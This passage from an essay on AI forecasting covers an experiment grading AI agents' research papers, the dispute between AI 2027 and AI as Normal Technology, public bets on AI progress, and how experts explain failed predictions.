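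The second experiment is directly relevant to recursive self-improvement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. The first question was whether a language model's "personality" can be broken into separately adjustable traits. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

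They rejected both papers, giving the one on personality a 2 and the one on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done the engineering almost unaided, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the human authors' ideas. But they abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that failed and concluded that none could work, which its grader called a "proof by example" fallacy.

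The agents' own automated reviews never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it made similar mistakes but used up its budget in just over two days.

Twelve collaborators recorded their predictions in a survey before they saw any results. One skipped the open-ended question about how the agents might fail, so some of the counts below are out of eleven.

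| Prediction | Beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A paper good enough for a weak accept | Median 30% | Neither paper |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | Yes |
| Obvious formatting errors | 7 of 11 | Yes, both papers were too long |
| A loop of errors the agent couldn't resolve | 9 of 11 | No |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 | None in the logs, though one grader suspected it |

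The forecasters were right to doubt the papers, but they expected the agents to fail at engineering, and the agents did it well. The forecasters also gave a median 60% chance of a more moderate success, such as a result that impressed the reviewers. The graders found a few minor results interesting, so it isn't clear how to score that prediction.

The survey doesn't show how the rival camps would have done, because the twelve forecasters didn't include Narayanan, Kapoor or anyone who wrote AI 2027. Two of the forecasters, David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris, also reviewed the agents' work, and one member of the core team coauthored the human paper on tables. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues state that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They released the reviews and invited critics to collaborate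 on further studies.

Bias is unlikely to fully explain scores as low as 1 and 2. The larger problem is that two questions can't represent AI research, and no human researcher attempted them in six days for comparison. AI research also involves more than open-ended questions, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI might accelerate the field without the skills they tested.

An AI 2027 author could reasonably take the result as support for the scenario, in which AI masters coding before the rest of research. In the August update, Brendan Halstead, who helps produce the AI Futures forecasts, cites preliminary results from another group, P-Zero Research. These results suggest that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, matches expert humans in research judgment on tasks with checkable answers. They don't contradict the CRUX study, which tested an older model, Opus 4.8, on tasks without checkable answers.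 Running newer models on open-ended questions, as CRUX plans to do, would be more informative than either result alone.

### A change of emphasis from Narayanan

In September 2025, AI as Normal Technology said that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. Narayanan said in his July 2026 keynote that it "is achievable in the lab". He argued that it would not by itself bring humanlike AI, a transformed economy or superintelligence, and that people who treat these as one event are confusing themselves.

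He also pointed out that a company could mean very different things by it. At one extreme, an AI might try thousands of small changes to its own design and keep whatever worked, which he called "glorified hyperparameter search". At the other, it might replace the creativity of all the world's AI researchers.

He and Kapoor had already written in 2025 that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, so that conclusion predates this distinction, though his estimate of how near self-improvement is has changed. The distinction may still look like moving the goalposts, because he drew it when companies were claiming to be close to self-improvement, and it makes their success less damaging to his view. He still said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He didn't say which kind of self-improvement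 would count, which makes it harder to hold him to this.

### Grading a scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their first grades for *AI 2027* in February 2026. They estimated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the 85% they had forecast.

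AI 2027 scored worst on its prediction of how much AI would speed up software research. The scenario was written before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and the AI Futures Project told a reader that its estimate for early 2025 had therefore been too high. By late 2025 the speed-up had only reached about the level originally estimated for early 2025. One of the graders, replying to a critic at Second Thoughts, said the low score mostly reflected this correction rather than slow growth since. Both explanations are fair, but the original estimate was still a prediction, and it was wrong.

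They had also published a graph of AI's progress on longer coding tasks that contained an error. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as their model implied, but 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed. They reported both numbers, so readers could judge the published graph as well as the model behind it.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of that rise may come from a change in method, because the group dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts that contained the SWE-bench miss. It admitted other errors, such as the prediction that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which did not happen. The biggest miss was on how much the public would worry about AI, and the group wondered whether it should have chosen a different survey question. The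 question may have been poor, but the group would not have reconsidered it if the result had matched the forecast.

### Two milestones and several dates

The three AI 2027 authors who later signed the joint essay already expected strong AGI after 2027 when the scenario came out. Lifland explained in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, so the title gives a date that he already thought slightly early.

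| Median forecast | April 2025 | Late 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI: Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 | |
| Strong AGI: Larsen | 2031 | 2033 | |
| Strong AGI: Lifland | 2031 | 2035 | |
| Automated coder: Kokotajlo | | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |

The strong AGI dates come from the joint essay and the last row from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's forecast for the automated coder moved about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028. His 2030 date is for strong AGI, so the gap between the two dates doesn't mean he brought AGI forward by two years. An AI that replaces a company's programmers may still be unable to do most other jobs. In August the authors said their forecasts had become slightly earlier again.

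During 2025 the AI 2027 authors moved their dates later, towards the other camp, and in early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again. Nobody can say whether the gap between the camps narrowed, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't give a date for strong AGI.

### Whether either view could turn out wrong

Both camps have been accused of making claims that no result could refute. Narayanan and Kapoor partly invited the charge by saying that many readers see their thesis as "almost tautological". They predicted that AI would change the economy slowly but allowed for models improving quickly, so neither outcome would count against them. The AI 2027 team has pressed them to describe 2035 or 2045. They have declined, replying that detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already share AI 2027's assumptions, and that their own view is "as much a prescription as a prediction".

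That is a reasonable way to advise a government, but a prescription can't turn out false the way a forecast can. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique on LessWrong, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but even if that's so, the essay could still be right. Their best defence is that they have named a result that would prove them wrong, which is strong AGI within a decade.

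AI 2027 can accommodate a delay by treating it as a slower pace. Its stated method is to write a detailed scenario, see how fast reality follows it, and adjust the dates. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. A slow year changes the dates but not the scenario, much as blaming an auxiliary assumption protects a theory. Since August 2026, its forecasters have also assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so if a government slows it down, a missed date will no longer count against them.

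They reply that the method could fail, because events could go in a different direction. They also publish their errors and move their dates both earlier and later, which people who only want to protect a story rarely do. Still, their confidence has less support than it seems to. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on coding speed, revenue and the length of tasks AI can do, gave almost the same date for the automated coder. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

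If AI fully automates coding, the two camps may get a real test. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from that point to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. If superintelligence hasn't arrived five years after coding is automated, both will have been badly wrong by their own figures. If AI can do virtually everything people do within those five years, and companies deploy it, that would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view by their own account.

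Both sides would still have to agree on what had happened. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that people may not know whether anyone has built AGI, even after the fact, and that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible on some definitions. In their joint essay, the two sides said they were continuing to work together on measures that would distinguish the two futures. Those measures will be most useful if the camps settle them before a company claims to have an automated coder.

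## Public bets on AI progress

The camps behind AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology are still looking for a measure they both accept. People who bet against each other have to agree on one before they bet, along with when the bet will be settled and what the loser will pay.

The classic example is a 1980 bet on metal prices between the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich expected a growing population to run short of resources, while Simon expected human ingenuity to make them cheaper. Simon let Ehrlich and two colleagues choose five metals, and bet that their inflation-adjusted prices would fall over ten years. All five fell, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. But Ehrlich didn't change his mind about population growth, and each man still thought the other was measuring the wrong things. A few years later, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen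 Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets on other trends, such as the gap between the world's richest and poorest people. Simon turned them down because he thought such trends were poor measures of human welfare.

### What the odds reveal

Remmelt and Marcus bet on whether there would be an AI market crash by the end of 2026. One of them risked $5,000 to win $25,000, so he would break even, on average, if he won one time in six. Both also published their own probabilities, so anyone can work out what each expected to gain.

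| | Chance of a crash | If it crashes | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remmelt | 25% | +$25,000 | −$5,000 | +$2,500 |
| Marcus | 4% | −$25,000 | +$5,000 | +$3,800 |

Remmelt and Marcus both accepted the bet because each expected a profit. From the odds alone, an outsider could infer only that Remmelt puts the chance above 17% and Marcus puts it below. Two people who barely disagree, at 18% and 16%, could have made the same bet as two people at 90% and 1%.

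Remmelt will almost certainly lose. To win, he needs at least two of three collapses in revenue, one of which is Nvidia's data-centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion in a quarter. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) puts the latest figure at $89 billion. A loss wouldn't prove that 25% was a foolish estimate, since events with a 25% chance fail to happen three times out of four on average.

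### Caplan's exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, set his labour economics students a midterm in autumn 2022, and ChatGPT later got a D on it. In *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023), he wrote that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria.

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, bet the economist Bryan Caplan $500 at even odds that an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Caplan grades the exams himself. If Barnett thinks the grading is unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace an exam with an older one.

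Three months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. Only three students had scored higher, and an A required 60. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan said he would have expected a C that year and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He still didn't concede, because he gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck and inflation was shrinking the real value of what he would have to pay.

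Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his blog post about the exam during training. Friends assured him that it hadn't, but he checked anyway by giving it the midterm for a new course, for which no earlier Caplan exams existed. It scored 74 out of 90, higher than any of his students. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023), Caplan wrote, "This is the real deal." He could reasonably have used his suspicion to dismiss the earlier result, but he tested it and dropped it when the new evidence went against it.

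It also helps that Caplan was marking against his own interest. Some readers thought he marked too harshly and took off points because GPT-4 didn't share his politics. For example, GPT-4 lost marks for not saying that the real purpose of an experiment with a universal basic income would be to convince its supporters that they were wrong. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked GPT-4 on the first exam himself and also gave it an A, but warned that the margin was too small to be sure of winning the bet.

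Caplan changed his mind about what the software can do, but that didn't commit him to a view about the economy. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon and expects it to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity and the internet did. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan judges it plausible that the world economy has changed drastically in at least one year by the end of 2044, and loses $1,000 otherwise. Caplan's views on the software and the economy are consistent, and a reader of his original bet had already objected that exam results are weak evidence of the skills people need at work.

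### Barnett's earlier bet

Barnett had previously bet on slow progress himself. In April 2022, he and Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which challenged people who thought AI could well become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. It listed several milestones, including a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU and a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of these had happened by the end of 2025. Two people took the bet at even odds.

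By November 2022 Barnett expected to lose. He conceded in March 2023, and Tamay Besiroglu conceded that December, two years before the deadline. In a comment on the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett explained that his forecasts for AI had been "simply too long" and that he had not noticed that existing benchmark trends already implied he would lose unless progress slowed sharply.

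These reasons support each other less than they seem to. If the trends already pointed to a loss, even someone who expected AGI to take decades should have refused the bet, and losing it was only weak evidence that AGI is near. Months before he looked closely at the milestones, Barnett had already moved his forecasts to earlier dates. He is therefore the clearest example here of someone who lost a bet and changed his wider view, but the bet probably didn't cause the change. By January 2023 he was betting on fast progress against Caplan.

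### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, disagree about how abruptly AI will become powerful. Christiano expects a few years of visibly accelerating growth, while Yudkowsky expects much less warning. After a long debate in late 2021, they agreed to bet on whether an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold at it. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher. They staked only their reputations as forecasters.

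On those figures, a gold medal was twice as likely if Yudkowsky was right, a likelihood ratio of 2. After a gold, someone who had trusted the two men equally would give Yudkowsky's model 67% and Christiano's 33%. If no AI won gold, the ratio in Christiano's favour would be 92 to 84, or about 1.1, which would raise his share only from 50% to 52%. Christiano originally suggested that people might adjust their trust this way, but he moved the suggestion to a footnote after a reader pointed out that neither man had spent much time thinking about the Olympiad.

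He also wrote down how a gold medal would change his own forecasts. It would raise his probability of economically transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to about 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds. Few forecasters say beforehand how much losing a bet should lower their confidence in their theory, and doing so makes a later excuse much easier to spot.

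The terms were unclear. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had spoken of an AI built before the contest. Traders on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems if it had never seen them. Christiano told them that at that point he would judge only by the 2025 contest. Before it began, he posted detailed rules on the market's page. The AI had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours, would get no credit for partial solutions, and could not make a hundred attempts and submit the best. Christiano said he would not love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory based on a later attempt, but would not think it crazy, because they would have been predicting different events.

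In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on self-reported results if the company had not disclosed its method beforehand. But Christiano had already said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and a comment under his 2022 post reports that he confirmed the result.

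He had explained his low estimate before the contest, when he could still have won the bet. He had competed in the Olympiad himself and thought he had overestimated the difficulty of a task in his own field. He also thought public progress in AI mathematics had been close to the 90th percentile of what he expected. Conceding the bet did not require him to say whether his 25% had become 40%. Neither system solved the sixth problem, usually the hardest, so the 2025 result did not contradict his more confident forecast, which gave an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

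### Why Christiano and Yudkowsky found so little to bet on

Christiano admitted that the Olympiad had little to do with their main dispute. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so the result could not show whether progress is gradual in fields where many people are competing. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and both men were optimistic about similar methods. He thought many other questions would be relevant to these points, but the two could not find one on which they disagreed.

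Yudkowsky proposed several events that he considered more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could win only once it was too late for such a doubling, which he expected to be shortly before everyone died. Christiano suggested paying out when the end looked close enough, but conceded that this was unsatisfying.

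In 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky found a way round the problem of payment. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the optimist (Caplan) pays first, so the pessimist (Yudkowsky) can spend the money before the predicted end. The pessimist pays back more if humans are still living on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030. A reader of the post said that, apart from the public debate, the bet was really just a loan. The bet also can't help the two camps agree, because nobody will be alive to change their mind if Yudkowsky wins.

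Near-term bets are also difficult because Yudkowsky thinks the future is hard to predict and so spreads his probabilities widely. Even on the Olympiad, he would say only that gold was more likely than Christiano thought. At 16%, he would expect to lose the bet. Christiano was uneasy about this and would have preferred a question on which Yudkowsky held the more unusual view and Christiano was closer to 50%. They looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

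### Alexander, Marcus and the bets still open

Scott Alexander and Vitor made an even-odds bet on image composition. The stake was $100 according to Alexander and $3,000 according to Surge AI. In December 2024 Alexander judged that Google's Imagen 3 had got three of the five pictures right, which was enough for him to win. A LessWrong post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, counted four. But Alexander had already embarrassed himself once by claiming victory too early, and when he couldn't reach Edwin Chen of Surge AI to confirm the result, he let the bet run to its deadline.

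Gwern's verdict in June 2025 was slightly generous. He accepted an orange-looking basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. This didn't change the result, since there were five successes and only three were needed. In his announcement, Alexander asks Vitor for the money but doesn't report whether Vitor still thinks that such systems lack a model of the world.

Alexander took his win as support for his theory that real understanding is just matching deeper patterns. But progress was slower than he had predicted in June 2022, when he expected these problems to go away with "a few months of future research". The bet's terms gave him three years, so he lost no money when that forecast failed, and someone who looked only at the payout wouldn't notice the error.

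Gary Marcus, who disputed what Alexander's win proved, had already made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI and expects rapid progress. They agreed odds of 10 to 1 on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They took the criteria from two of Marcus's essays, so if he loses, he can't object that somebody else chose the test. Some of the criteria will still need subjective judgment, since they include books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays good enough for an Oscar.

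In a much older bet, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wagered against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029.

### What the losers gave up

Michael Vassar, who bet $500 on another Olympiad question, asked his opponent how to turn winning such bets "into people actually updating", and the opponent published the exchange in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. The other bets suggest that some people do update, though often not because they lost. Barnett changed his wider view before he conceded. Caplan changed his view of the software as soon as he saw the exam results, with almost six years of the bet left to run, but kept his doubts about the economy. Christiano conceded the narrow claim and had already published how he thought losing should affect his broader forecasts. Ehrlich conceded only the narrow claim.

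None of Barnett, Caplan and Christiano tried to escape the result by blaming the terms. Barnett criticised his own milestones, but he called them his mistake and conceded early. The public objection to a result came from Marcus, who was not a party to that bet. Agreeing to terms in advance seems to make them harder to dispute later, although people willing to bet in public may also be unusually willing to admit mistakes.

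A loss can support the loser's wider view. In a comment on Caplan's post, Yudkowsky recalled betting several thousand dollars in 2016 that DeepMind's AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and losing. He had underestimated AI, so the loss gave him no reason to worry less about it, and by January 2017 he was betting that the world would end.

### Chosen bets, small stakes and single results

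Bettors choose both their opponents and their questions, so a record of wins is hard to interpret without the odds. When Caplan published a complete list of his bets, he had won all 20 that had come due, and he argued that a long winning streak almost certainly reflects superior knowledge and judgment. If each bet had been a coin toss, the chance of such a streak would be about one in a million. But if he only accepted bets he was 90% likely to win, the chance would be 12%, and he would need no special insight beyond picking opponents who were badly wrong. Christiano made a related point about his Olympiad forecast. Yudkowsky had picked it out as the Christiano forecast he most disagreed with, so it was more likely to be a bad one than most of Christiano's forecasts.

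Refusing to bet is also hard to interpret. Caplan noted that Yudkowsky has many followers, yet years passed before one other person, Greg Colburn, accepted a bet on the end of the world. The followers might be less worried than they claim. They might equally dislike owing money in 2030, or not want to spend time negotiating terms.

Many of the stakes are too small to matter much to the bettors. One exception is Andrew Ho, who has staked $200,000 on Moll's side of the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*. But a larger stake isn't necessarily a more exact measure of belief. A programmer who fears that AI will take her job might bet on fast progress at poor odds, as insurance. A well-known forecaster probably cares more about the embarrassment of losing in public than about $500, so he has a reason to word the question cautiously or not bet at all.

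The hardest objection to answer is that one result is weak evidence about a theory. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five problems the AI systems solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far beyond anything a system had managed. If so, much of the evidence that should have changed Christiano's view since 2022 had arrived before the contest. The result was also close. If each system had solved one fewer problem, both companies would have scored 28, matching Google's silver-medal score the year before, and Christiano would have won the bet even though the systems were hardly any weaker.

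Christiano's remedy was to make more bets. Suppose he and Yudkowsky had made many independent bets, with Christiano giving each event an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%. An observer who began by trusting them equally would need five straight Yudkowsky wins to become more than 95% confident in his model over Christiano's, but 33 straight Christiano wins to become that confident in Christiano's.

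## How forecasters explain their failed predictions

Most forecasters never bet, so no opponent holds them to a date or a wording. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held experts to their forecasts another way, by having them set their own terms in private. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers forecasts he collected from the 1980s until 2003 from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living.

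### What the experts owed their own forecasts

For some forecasts, Tetlock asked each expert beforehand how likely her own view of the situation was to be right, how likely each outcome was if it was right, and how likely each outcome was if the main rival view was right. Those answers contain a prior and a likelihood ratio, so Bayes' rule gives the posterior she should reach without relying on anyone else's opinion of the evidence.

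Once the outcome was known, Tetlock questioned the experts again. Those who had been wrong changed their views less than their own earlier estimates implied they should. He divided the experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many small ones. After a wrong forecast, foxes made 59% of the implied change and hedgehogs made 19%.

Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her view, and then something happens that she had said was four times as likely if the rival view were true. Her confidence should fall to 50%, since her 4-to-1 odds become even. A typical fox would lower it only to about 62%, and a typical hedgehog to about 74%.

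Tetlock catalogued the reasons experts gave when their forecasts failed. Some said they were right but early, and others said they had been almost right. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power, for example, could point to the coup of August 1991, which might have succeeded with more determined plotters. Others said that the outcome was a fluke, or that the conditions for their forecast had never been met, for instance because a government had not followed the policy they assumed. Experts whose forecasts had failed found such arguments more convincing than did experts whose forecasts had succeeded.

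Any of these defences can be true. Quebec voted against independence in 1995 by just over one percentage point, so someone who had predicted that it would leave Canada was almost right. Tetlock accepted this and rescored the forecasts, giving credit for being early or close. The gap in accuracy between foxes and hedgehogs shrank but did not disappear.

The fluke defence is weaker than it sounds, because the experts had already allowed for flukes. If an expert says an outcome has a 20% chance even if her view is right, Bayes' rule uses that figure to work out how much she should update. If she then refuses to update because the outcome was unlucky, she counts the bad luck twice. "Almost right" is a better defence when she has learned something new, such as how close the coup came to succeeding.

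### Remembering a better forecast

A forecaster who misremembers her prediction may not realize that it failed. In 1988 Tetlock asked experts how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. When he later asked them to recall their answers, they gave figures that were on average 31 percentage points higher than their original ones, according to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015).

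Hindsight bias is the tendency to remember having thought an outcome more likely than one did. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; published as a journal article in 1975) reported the classic experiment. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to reproduce their original probabilities, and then to say which events they believed had happened.

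For events they thought had happened, about three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. Based on the lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the data, a student who had originally said 50% would typically remember about 73% if she thought the event had happened and 39% if she thought it hadn't.

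Raising a probability after the event can be reasonable. In Fischhoff and Beyth's example, someone draws two red and two blue balls from an urn of unknown contents, putting each one back, and then draws another blue. She should now think blue was more likely all along than she had supposed. But what she learned about the urn doesn't change the estimate she gave before the draw, and the students had to report their own earlier estimates.

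The experiment was small, and only 53% of the students who made predictions were in class for the second round, though the researchers mailed questionnaires to the rest. Larger reviews confirm the bias but suggest it is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of only 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) put the average effect at 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome would give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

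Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also found that hindsight bias varied in a way that suggested it came more from ordinary thinking than from vanity. A forecaster who says "I always thought this might happen" may therefore be sincere, but her sincerity doesn't replace a written record of what she predicted.

### The flood that did not come

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, who said beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. The researchers and their assistants joined the group covertly. By their account, when no flood came, Martin announced that the group's faith had saved the world, and believers who had avoided publicity began seeking converts. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

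Thomas Kelly disputed nearly all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using recently unsealed archives. He found that the group had been looking for converts well before the date, and that it gave up its beliefs and broke apart soon afterward. The researchers had also interfered. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the story.

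Kelly's account fits the group better than it fits Martin, who went on claiming to receive messages from space for decades under the name Sister Thedra. But if researchers helped to cause what they reported, the episode is weak evidence of how believers behave when left alone. Tetlock's experts are a better guide, and most of them changed their views in the right direction, but not far enough.

### Marking one's own work

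Ray Kurzweil, whose bet on the Turing test is still open, has published unusually many predictions with specific dates. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as correct and 12 as essentially correct, for a success rate of 86%.

Other graders disagree widely with Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions. Volunteers organised by Stuart Armstrong put the share of his 2009 predictions that came true much nearer to half. The programmer and blogger Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), says that 7% of the predictions Kurzweil graded came true.

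A gap between 7% and 86% can't come from disputes over a few borderline cases, so the graders must have interpreted the predictions differently. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 "the majority of text" would come from dictation software. People didn't dictate most text in 2009, so a grader who applies that test must mark the prediction false. A grader who asks whether good dictation software was on sale might give it partial credit, because the technology existed and was improving. The lenient reading isn't absurd, but it leaves out the word "majority", which was the only risky part of the prediction.

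Luu's 7% is one person's grading, just as the 86% is, and he judges both reasoning and outcomes severely. Independent grades from several people who don't know who made each prediction would be more convincing than either figure.

### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. The first deadline passed in September 2025. That October, Amodei said that some people thought he had been wrong, but that the prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with.

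| | March 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose code | Not stated | Anthropic's and some of its customers' |
| Share written by AI | 90% | 90% |
| When | By September 2025 | "Now" |

The second version is narrower. Listeners in March would not have taken "the code" to mean only code at a company that sells a coding tool. If Amodei had named Anthropic at the start, the forecast would have been easier to fulfil and much less newsworthy.

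Even the narrow version is doubtful. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's products and systems in May 2026. If that share had passed 90% the previous autumn, Anthropic would presumably have said so. Amodei could still have been right on a looser count, such as one that includes scripts people run once and throw away, but he had not specified one.

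His critics can overreach too. According to Anthropic, the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, so anyone who expected AI coding to stall was further from the truth than he was. Some people also remember him predicting that programmers would have nothing left to do, but in the same answer he said they would still have to specify what they wanted a program to do. The fairest verdict is that he was wrong about the date and scope but right about the direction. "Right but early" describes that reasonably well, as long as the forecast isn't counted as a success.

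Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes a similar attitude to the company's larger forecast. Its author thinks powerful AI by early 2027 is only about 6% likely, but gives Anthropic some credit for making predictions at all. He would have liked more precise predictions, including intermediate ones. Forecasters who name a figure and a month deserve some credit because their forecasts are easier to prove wrong than a claim that AI will soon change everything.

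### A sceptic's record

Luu's main subject is Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster who argues that the AI industry is a bubble built on technology that has stopped improving. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said large tech companies were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, and its operating profit rose from $47 billion to $83 billion.

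Zitron also attacked Google's forecast that its Gemini assistant would have 500 million users by the end of the year, calling it "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired". Gemini reached 750 million. As Luu points out, one miss at that level of confidence is worse than several misses by someone who claimed 60% confidence.

Luu is openly contemptuous of Zitron, so his method deserves scrutiny. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, read or skimmed the posts it linked to, and rejected some of its readings. He dropped predictions that could not be proved wrong. When a reader noticed that one forecast was probably about GPT-4.5, not GPT-5, Luu corrected it and admitted that his post almost certainly contained other errors. Luu chose and scored the predictions himself, so this is not an independent audit, but readers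 can check the quotations.

Someone on Reddit listed among Zitron's mistakes a claim that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the post and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. Luu counted the prediction as neither a failure nor a success. It was correct, because OpenAI raised the money, but it was almost certain to be, since any company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other.

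Zitron stood by his prediction but wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time". Luu found that Zitron made fewer dated claims after that, and more claims that nobody could ever prove wrong. This change may not be evasive, since the timing of a crash is harder to predict than the crash itself. But when a forecaster stops giving dates after missing some, readers can't tell whether he is early or wrong.

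Zitron's defenders say he is early, not wrong. They may turn out to be right about a financial crash. But only a prediction can be early, so the defence doesn't apply to his claims about the past, such as his statement in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago".

Luu compares him with Paul Ehrlich, who lost the bet on metal prices. In 1971 Ehrlich said, "I would take even money that England will not exist in the year 2000." Asked about it later, he agreed that he would have lost that bet, then added that England was "having all kinds of problems, just like everybody else". The concession was honest, but the addition replaced his prediction that a country would end with a description that fits any country in any year.

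### One wrong number or a wrong method

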